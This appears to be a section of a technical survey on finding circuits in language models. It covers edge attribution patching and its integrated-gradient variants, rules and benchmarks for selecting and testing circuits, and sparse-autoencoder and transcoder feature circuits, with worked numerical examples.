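One backward pass is enough because $x_v$ is a plain sum of the senders' outputs. A small change to $x_v$ has the same effect whichever sender it comes from, so all edges into $v$ share a gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiver inputs, so 157 activation differences and 445 gradients yield all 32,491 scores. Each gradient must be taken with respect to that receiver's own input, because the gradient with respect to the residual stream would also include routes that bypass the receiver.

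The scores of a component's outgoing edges add up to its ordinary attribution patching score, because the gradient at its output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds. If a head's two outgoing edges score +3 and −3, the head scores zero and is missed in a ranking of components, but both edges stand out in a ranking of edges.

Suppose a receiver reads one number from each of two senders, $a$ and $b$, and the metric is the square of their sum. On the clean prompt, $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, so the input is 4 and the metric is 16. On the corrupted prompt, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so both the input and the metric are 1. The slope at the clean input is $2 \times 4 = 8$. Sender $a$ changes by 2 and gets a score of 16, while $b$ changes by 1 and gets 8. Patching the edges separately lowers the metric by 12 for $a$ and 7 for $b$.

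EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so two fully redundant edges can both get a score of zero, whereas ACDC would keep one of them. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had selected worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task. This combination takes far less compute than running ACDC on the full graph.

### EAP with integrated gradients

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the single gradient with an average. The method blends the token vectors of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend. On the name task, only the vector for the second "John" changes, moving from "Sally" to "John" in equal steps. With $m$ steps, the score is

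$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{blend } k/m}.$$

In the worked example, if the receiver's input moves steadily from 1 to 4, the average slope along the way is 5.

| Edge patched | EAP | EAP-IG, exact average | Measured fall in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $a$ | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| From $b$ | 8 | 5 | 7 |
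| Both | 24 | 15 | 15 |

EAP-IG is exact for both edges together, but less accurate than EAP for $b$ alone. Hanna and colleagues also found mixed results in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG did not consistently have smaller errors than EAP, and it ranked the full list of edges less accurately. But its scores correlated better with the measured effects on all six tasks, and its top 50 edges generally overlapped more with the true top 50, which matters most for building a small circuit.

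Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which takes five forward and backward passes. Three steps gave circuits about as good as fifty, so an accurate integral does not seem essential. Even averaging only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

The placement of the steps introduces some error. The formula above includes the clean prompt but not the corrupted one, so five steps in the worked example give an average slope of 5.6 rather than 5. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) instead takes the gradient at the middle of each interval, which gives exactly 5 here and is generally more accurate for the same compute.

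Blending also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, because its gradient is zero on the clean prompt but generally nonzero on a blend. With midpoints, no step falls on the clean prompt, where it would contribute nothing.

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed a different method from EAP-IG, which blends the activations of components. Some later papers, including *EAP-GP*, write the formula for EAP-IG as if it did this too. Marks and colleagues' method keeps the prompt fixed and moves the outputs of one layer's components from corrupted to clean. Only that layer is disturbed when the gradients are computed, which is closer to what patching does. But each layer needs its own passes. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, 12 MLP layers and the token vectors, so five steps would take 125 passes, compared with 5 for EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods produced about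 equally good circuits.

### Changing the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues noticed that, for an edge they examined on the name task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method, EAP-GP, lets the model determine the path. It starts at the clean activation and repeatedly takes a step that brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt:

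$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla\,\big\|G(\gamma_j) - G(x')\big\|^2,$$

where $G(\gamma_j)$ is the output at the current point and $G(x')$ is the corrupted output. The method then averages the gradients of the metric along this path and multiplies the average by the same activation difference as before.

The table compares circuits that keep 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges (about 812). Each percentage is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean metrics that the circuit recovers.

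| Method | Name task | Greater-than | Time, name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The improvement on the name task is large, but it's doubtful that saturation explains it. A flat stretch of the path correctly adds nothing to the integral, because the metric isn't changing there. If too few steps landed on the steep part, taking more steps should help, but Hanna and colleagues saw little benefit from more than three. EAP-GP also doesn't compute a true path integral, because it multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference instead of by the steps it took, and its update rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation. The method may do better because it measures gradients at more informative points.

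Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe *CircuitKIT*, a software library with thirteen circuit-finding algorithms. They estimate that EAP-GP needs about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, while the table shows a nearly fivefold difference. They recommend EAP-IG as the default.

Two more recent alternatives have also done well in tests. Arora and colleagues put RelP's modified gradients into both EAP and EAP-IG and report good results for edges between heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid corrupted prompts. They compute gradients on five paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that the gradients of many prompts share. On twelve tasks in two small models, their rankings of heads were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG. However, the method scores components and not edges, so it can't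 show how the components connect.

### From scores to a circuit

The same edge scores can produce very different circuits. Consider a network with token vectors E, two components A and B, and logits L, with A before B. Suppose the six edges have these scores:

| E→A | A→B | A→L | E→L | B→L | E→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | −4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The simplest rule keeps the $n$ edges with the largest scores. Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, which favours A→L, whereas ranking by signed score puts this negative edge last.

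Either way, the selection can include components with no outgoing edge, which cannot affect the output, and components with no incoming edge, which receive only corrupted information. Hanna and colleagues delete both kinds, repeating the process because each deletion can create more of them.

They also use a greedy search to avoid some dead ends. The search starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. This guarantees that every component has a route to the output, but not that it has an input.

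A fourth option is integer programming, which *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses to find the connected circuit with the highest total score. The table shows what is left after removing dead ends.

| Rule | At most 3 edges | At most 4 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute scores | E→A, A→L | E→A, A→L, E→L |
| Largest signed scores | E→L | E→A, A→B, B→L, E→L |
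| Greedy, absolute scores | E→A, A→L, E→L | E→A, A→L, E→L |
| Highest signed total | E→A, A→B, B→L | E→A, A→B, B→L, E→L |

With three edges, the four rules give four different circuits. Component B is missing from three of them because its edge to the logits has a low score, even though the edge into it has the second-highest score.

Dead ends are also a problem in practice. Hanna and colleagues found that, on subject-verb agreement, removing them from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges left nothing. The circuit needs the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, but EAP had scored that edge too low.

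Noise in the scores can also affect the selection. When Nikankin and colleagues scored GPT-2 small on ten samples of the name task, 9.1% of edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others. They therefore tried keeping only edges whose average score had a confidence interval entirely above or below a threshold. Their formula divides the spread between resamples by the square root of the number of resamples, although that spread already measures the uncertainty of the average. With ten resamples, the intervals are about a third as wide as they should be, so the filter is more lenient than one using correct 95% intervals.

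Nikankin and colleagues also tried reserving a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges and filling the rest by absolute score. Their best combinations of these techniques with integer programming beat the greedy search on four of six model-task pairs, for each of two measures of circuit quality. The gains were mostly small. Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores, but these reproduced the model's behaviour only slightly better. They take this as a sign that the scores are inaccurate. Another possible reason is that edges interact, so even exact individual effects would not add up to the effect of a whole circuit.

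A set of edges also doesn't specify which routes through it matter. If two edges lead into a component and two lead out, the circuit contains all four routes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a method that instead scores complete routes from the token vectors to the logits.

The analyst still has to choose the circuit's size. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, and tried sizes from 30 to 2,000 edges. In ACDC, the threshold $\tau$ determines the size indirectly.

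In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) keeps the scores of all edges, more than 79,000 in Gemma 2 2B, instead of choosing which edges to keep, and compares their rankings between tasks. For addition problems, the rankings fell into about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

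## Testing the circuits that gradient scores find

The same edge scores can produce several different circuits, so researchers need tests to choose between them. In the earliest tests, they compared a circuit with one that people had worked out by hand. In later tests, they run the circuit and check whether it behaves like the full model.

### Overlap with a hand-found circuit

If $C$ is the set of edges a method has chosen and $H$ is the hand-found set, then

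$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap H|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap H|}{|H|}.$$

Precision is the share of the edges a method keeps that are in the circuit found by hand, and recall is the share of that circuit's edges that the method keeps. Both depend on how many edges the method keeps, so Syed and colleagues varied that number and plotted recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of edges outside the circuit that the method keeps. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges and about 0.5 for a random one.

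"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared EAP with the slower ACDC search on the name, greater-than and docstring tasks. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third.

A method can have a large area under the curve and still find a poor circuit, because nearly all edges lie outside the hand-found one. Suppose 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are correct. A method that finds 90 of them with a false positive rate of 1% looks excellent on the curve, but it also includes 324 wrong edges, so its precision is only 22%. Syed and colleagues add that this test works only for tasks people already understand, and that hand-found circuits are imperfect. If a method finds a real component that people missed, its score goes down.

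### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $m(S)$ be the average metric on clean prompts when the edges in $S$ work normally and all others carry their values from the corrupted prompt. If $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, the normalized faithfulness that Hanna and colleagues use is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

On their version of the name task, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit that produces a difference of 2.30 therefore has a faithfulness of (2.30 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03), or 0.60. Components in the circuit recompute their outputs from whatever they receive, so one missing edge early in the network can distort all the later outputs.

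A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that matter. In the OR gate, $a + b - ab$, a circuit that contains only $a$ has a faithfulness of 1. Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria in their study of the name task. A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after one removes the same parts $K$ from both:

$$\left|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\,\right| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C.$$

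The circuit $\{a\}$ fails this test. Removing $a$ takes the circuit's output to 0, but $b$ keeps the full model's output at 1.

A circuit is minimal if every part $v$ matters in at least one situation. For each $v$ in $C$, there must be some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ that makes

$$\left|\,m(C \setminus K) - m\big(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})\big)\,\right|$$

large. In the circuit $\{a, b\}$, removing $b$ has no effect while $a$ is present, but it lowers the output from 1 to 0 once $a$ is gone. So $b$ belongs in the circuit.

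A full test of a circuit's completeness would remove every subset of its edges in turn, but a circuit with 30 edges has over a billion subsets, too many to check. Hanna and colleagues also found it unclear how to choose sensible random removals, so they did not test completeness. They selected edges by absolute score to try to encourage it.

### High overlap with no faithfulness

For the name task, Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit. This EAP circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%.

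This can happen because a circuit's parts depend on each other. If information has to pass through ten components in a row, a circuit with only nine of them has 90% of the components but produces nothing. A circuit can also contain the right components but lack the edges between them. The reference circuit may also be part of the cause. The hand-found circuit for the name task leaves out MLPs, so a method could match all of its heads and still miss an MLP that the model needs.

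For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues instead built the reference circuit from exact patching scores. Above about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped with this reference more than EAP-IG's did but was much less faithful, probably because it lacked the crucial edge from the token vectors to the first MLP.

Overlap is still informative at the extremes. When Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, its faithfulness correlated at 0.86 with its overlap with the other task's circuit. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

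Moderate overlap between two circuits predicts little about how well each works on the other's task. For example, the circuits for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems") and for naming the country a capital belongs to have an overlap of 0.58. On the capitals task, the category circuit reached 61% of the faithfulness of that task's own circuit, but the capitals circuit reached only 20% on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference, which is probably due to the category circuit being much larger.

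### Circuits built from exact patching scores

Hanna and colleagues also patched every edge of GPT-2 small and built circuits from the measured effects. These circuits show how good EAP and EAP-IG circuits would be if their scores had no approximation error.

| Task | Faithfulness with EAP and EAP-IG | Faithfulness with exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Name task | Both level off near 0.6 | Soon above 0.8 |
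| Gender bias | Both exceed 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | No clear lead |
| Capital to country | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 | No clear lead |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP near 0 until 1,000 edges, EAP-IG far better | Far better than EAP |
| Word to category | At 2,000 edges, about 1 for EAP-IG with KL divergence and 0.5 for EAP | Below EAP-IG with KL divergence |

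Exact patching clearly outperformed the approximate methods only on the name and gender-bias tasks, and on the name task it did so only when the metric was logit difference, not KL divergence. On the category task, the approximate method EAP-IG with KL divergence did better than exact patching, though Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have done so by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

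In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, EAP-IG again beat EAP wherever the two differed noticeably. Exact patching would have taken too much compute in these models.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced a shared test for circuit-finding methods in 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of fixing one circuit size, it measures the faithfulness of circuits $C_k$ that keep a share $k$ of the edges, and combines the results into two area scores:

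$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(C_k)\right|dk.$$

A good circuit has a high integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and a low integrated circuit-model distance (CMD). The two metrics can disagree because a circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

To see the effect, approximate each integral by averaging over circuits with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the edges:

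| Faithfulness at the four sizes | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The circuits in the second row double the behaviour and get the best CPR. But their CMD is no better than that of the circuits in the third row, which show none of the behaviour until every edge is restored.

Edin and colleagues used the benchmark to test GIM, their modified backward pass for interacting components. The table shows CPR for the three combinations of task and model for which every method has a score, and the average over all eleven combinations where available.

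| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Average of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| Edge mask learned by gradient descent | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 | – |
| EAP-IG combined with a learned mask | 2.23 | 1.88 | 1.22 | – |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |
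| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG on all eleven combinations. Edin and colleagues report the smallest gain on arithmetic, from 0.99 to 1.09, although they describe the gains as particularly large on tasks such as arithmetic.

These scores can be high because a circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour rather than reproducing it. On the name task in Gemma 2 2B, GIM scored 3.54, so its circuits produced on average about three and a half times the full model's effect. On CMD, which penalises exaggeration, GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG.

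The CPR test ranks edges by signed score and the CMD test by absolute score, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. If so, GIM is good for finding edges that promote the right answer but has no clear advantage for finding a circuit that behaves like the model.

The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, a research competition, also used this benchmark. Nikankin and colleagues entered their work on rules for selecting edges.

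### Why exact scores can give a worse circuit

In Qwen2.5, circuits from exact patching had a lower CPR than circuits from EAP-IG on both tasks. This can happen because a patching score measures the effect of changing one edge while everything else works normally, whereas a faithfulness test corrupts almost everything at once.

Suppose three components equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is

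$$f = 0.9\,(a + b - ab) + 0.1\,c.$$

Removing $a$ or $b$ alone has no effect, because the other makes up for it. Removing $c$ lowers the output by 0.1. Integrated gradients scores $a$ and $b$ at 0.45 each and $c$ at 0.1.

If the circuit can have only one component, choosing it by exact scores gives $c$ and a faithfulness of 0.1. Choosing it by integrated gradients gives $a$ or $b$ and a faithfulness of 0.9. The integrated gradients scores for $a$ and $b$ are bad estimates of their removal effects, but they lead to a much more faithful circuit.

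Integrated gradients also fails when the circuit has room for two components. It selects $a$ and $b$, which together reach only 0.9, while $a$ and $c$ would reach 1. A fixed score for each component can't reflect that $b$ adds nothing once $a$ is in the circuit. Scoring each component by restoring it on its own leads to the same choice, because $a$ and $b$ score 0.9 each and $c$ only 0.1. Finding $a$ and $c$ requires measuring the effects again after each choice.

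ACDC partly avoids the problem by testing each edge after earlier deletions. Hanna and colleagues therefore caution that circuits built from patching scores measured separately for each edge may be less accurate than ACDC's, even though each score is exact.

### Thresholds, small gaps and replacement values

A circuit's size depends on how much faithfulness is required. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text, one normally and one with small adversarial changes to its word vectors. Both got over 99% of name-task prompts right. Elimadi used EAP-IG to find how many edges each model needed.

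| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, but the adversarially trained one has a much smaller circuit at 95%. At 95%, the ordinary model's circuit contains about half of all its edges, so it hardly simplifies the model. The ties may only mean that Elimadi tested widely spaced sizes. The area under the curve of faithfulness against size conflicts with the 95% result, at 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. Papers that compare circuit sizes should therefore show the whole curve.

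Normalized scores also become unstable when the clean and corrupted metrics are close, because the formula divides by the gap between them. If the gap is 0.05, an error of 0.03 in the circuit's metric changes its faithfulness by 0.6. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in *Beyond Patching*, their study of circuit finding without corrupted prompts. On the greater-than task in Pythia 160M, a similar score that should lie between 0 and 1 rose above 1.5 and fell below −0.5 for every kind of method, including random rankings.

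The values used to replace excluded edges also matter. Hanna and colleagues take them from a corrupted prompt, while other studies use averages or zeros. Hanna and colleagues expected averages to give similar results, but in 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues warned that faithfulness scores are not robust to such choices. That year, Shi and colleagues proposed formal statistical tests of necessity, sufficiency and minimality. These tests can reduce the role of chance, but researchers still have to choose the replacement values.

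### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should also be consistent across examples and specific to its task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of these. They measure consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

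$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

They measure specificity with the specificity gap, which is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
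| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but share few neurons from one example to the next. In preliminary tests on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

High reuse percentages are less impressive than they look in some models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so each example's circuit has about 23 components. In the study's two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's task circuits. Each model has only 26 such blocks, so a method that strongly favours them can't vary its choice of components much between examples.

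A circuit's contents can also depend more on the method that found it than on the task it is for. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Edges may be more specific to a task than components are. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for any two tasks had a component overlap of at least 0.25, but their edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Most circuits also had almost no faithfulness on other tasks. This is compatible with Li and Subramani's results, because an MLP block can be necessary for many tasks without being sufficient for any of them.

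Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on the similarity threshold. Sun found about five groups of addition problems by requiring a correlation of at least 0.6 between edge scores. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 kinds of problem fell into one group, and as the threshold approached 1, each kind formed its own group.

Zhang and colleagues used paraphrases to make circuits less dependent on wording. On the name task in GPT-2 small, they compared their ranking of heads with the 26 heads found by hand. The average precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 as they varied the number of paraphrases per prompt from 2 to 15. This is evidence that the number of paraphrases matters little, but two different lists of heads can have the same precision. A more direct test of dependence on wording would compare the heads found with separate sets of paraphrases.

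In the main comparison, the method had an average precision of 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP and its variants and about 0.18 for a random ranking. Its ten highest-ranked heads were all in the hand-found circuit, matching EAP-IG, but it missed many of the heads that detect repeated words.

### Circuits as hypotheses

Li and Subramani still consider circuit discovery useful if researchers are careful about what they claim. They suggest that the low specificity may come from the models rather than the methods, because training may favour general-purpose operations that many tasks share. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

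On this view, a circuit is a hypothesis about where to look, and further experiments have to establish what its parts do. Nanda recommended using attribution patching in the same way. The view is a good defence of exploratory work, but it gives less support to editing a model based on its circuits, since changing a shared component is likely to affect other tasks.

Li and Subramani tested such hypotheses in a follow-up experiment. For each pair of tasks, they ablated the components that were in one circuit but not the other. Ablating the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so those components are a promising place to look for an addition mechanism. For Boolean logic, the name task and a multiple-choice task about colours, ablating the exclusive components did little more damage than ablating random ones.

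## Attribution to learned features

A circuit can pass every test of faithfulness and still be hard to understand, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known case, a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A high attribution score for this neuron doesn't show whether the network detected a cat face or the front of a car.

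The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit if they are 120° apart. They interfere a little, which matters less if the concepts rarely occur together. The drawback is that each neuron takes part in several concepts.

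### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An encoder computes the $f_i$ from $x$, and a decoder multiplies them by the directions and adds up the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature activations, so most features are zero on any given token. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as $x$ has entries.

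A transcoder has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activations at one point in the network. It can therefore replace the MLP's step of the computation, which makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another.

### The score of a single feature

Because $x$ is a sum, increasing $f_i$ by one unit moves $x$ by $v_i$. The chain rule then gives the slope of the metric $M$ with respect to the feature as $v_i^\top \nabla_x M$, and the attribution patching score is

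$$\hat I(f_i) = (f_i' - f_i)\; v_i^{\top}\nabla_x M,$$

where $f_i'$ is the feature's value on the corrupted prompt. One backward pass to $x$ is enough for all the features at that point.

Suppose $x$ has two entries and the gradient of the metric there is $(2, 1)$.

| Part of the activation | Clean | Corrupted | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, direction (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
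| Feature 2, direction (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| Error | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.3, −0.1) | (2, 1) | +0.1 |

The scores add up to −1.9, the same as the score for patching the whole activation. The autoencoder only divides this estimate into more readable parts and an error term.

A naive implementation that computes the error as $x$ minus the reconstruction would give every feature a score of zero, because changing a feature would change the reconstruction and the error by opposite amounts and leave $x$ the same. Marks and colleagues therefore hold the error constant when they compute the features' gradients, then restore the ordinary gradient for everything earlier in the network.

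### Features that switch on and off

Feature 2 in the table is inactive on the clean prompt but still gets a score, because its gradient depends only on what comes after it. Two common shortcuts would miss it. Multiplying the gradient by the clean activation gives zero for any inactive feature. Tracing the gradient along an edge into the feature also gives zero, because the edge passes through the encoder's ReLU, which is flat when the feature is off.

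For example, suppose the encoder's input for a feature is −0.5, and patching an earlier component would raise it to 1.5. The feature's activation would rise from 0 to 1.5, but the gradient at −0.5 is zero, so it predicts no change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes ReLU and top-k encoders as an additional source of curvature, but its one-step curvature correction can't help here because the ReLU is straight on both sides of its threshold, so the second derivative is zero too. Splitting the change into five equal steps would give an estimate of 1.2, because three of the steps start above the threshold.

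A top-k encoder keeps only the $k$ largest features and sets the rest to zero, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features. With $k = 1$ and encoder inputs of 3 and 2.9, raising the smaller input by 0.2 turns the first feature off and the second on at 3.1, but the gradient again predicts no change.

Scoring the effects of already encoded features is much easier. The estimates for GPT-2 small mentioned earlier were almost exact. Marks and colleagues also found attribution patching accurate for most features and errors in Pythia 70M, except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effects.

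### Sparse feature circuits

Because of those early layers, Marks and colleagues used their layer-by-layer version of integrated gradients, with ten steps, for the main experiments. They kept every feature and error term that scored above a threshold, then scored the edges between them by multiplying the gradients along each edge. For edges between successive residual streams, they subtracted the part that passes through the attention and MLP layers in between. For example, if the full slope from one feature to the other is 0.7, and a route through an MLP feature contributes $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, the direct edge gets a slope of 0.5.

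The main test was subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". The corrupted prompts switched the subject between singular and plural. Averaged over four sentence types, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few of the circuit's features destroyed the behaviour, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

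Two measurement choices make the circuits look smaller than they are. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from the third layer on, because early features mostly respond to specific words and may not apply to new sentences. They also counted each error term as one node, although it is a whole vector that can contain many features. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they repeated the test without error terms. Removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

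The errors accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so even a small reconstruction error can be responsible for much of a behaviour. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, similarly estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction by the best autoencoders of that time made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

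Smaller circuits are easier to read but tend to explain less of the behaviour. For sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance. Its features still suggest a sensible mechanism, in which some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause and help move that information to its end, and others promote the matching verb forms.

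Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment with RelP, which replaces gradients with modified backward rules. RelP found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with only one backward pass. This is good evidence that the multiple steps of integrated gradients are unnecessary for finding such circuits, at least in a model as small as Pythia 70M.

### Editing a classifier

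Marks and colleagues also tested whether features are meaningful enough to act on. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier could therefore do equally well on its training data by detecting gender or profession.

The feature circuit for its decisions contained 67 features. The researchers read examples of text that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means it ignores gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier got wrong most often.

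| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the edited classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the researchers predicted from the features' meanings what removing them would do, and the prediction held on people unlike those in the training data. They gave up judging neurons this way because almost none were interpretable. The neuron row is less informative, since removing 55 neurons is comparable to removing 55 features only if a neuron carries as much information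 as a feature.

### Attribution graphs

In sparse feature circuits, the original MLPs still perform the computation, so the gradient between two features is only a local approximation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead built a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later layers.

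For a given prompt, they also hold the attention weights and the normalization divisors at the values they had in the original model. Everything between one feature's output and another's input is then linear. If source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes the vector $d_s$, and target feature $t$ reads the stream with the encoder vector $e_t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top} J\, d_s,$$

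where $J$ is the fixed linear map that carries the source's output to the target. (For a source that writes to several layers, one adds up a term of this kind for each.) Suppose two sources contribute 0.6 and 0.5 to a target, and its constant term is −0.2. The target's input is exactly 0.9, with no approximation error to correct.

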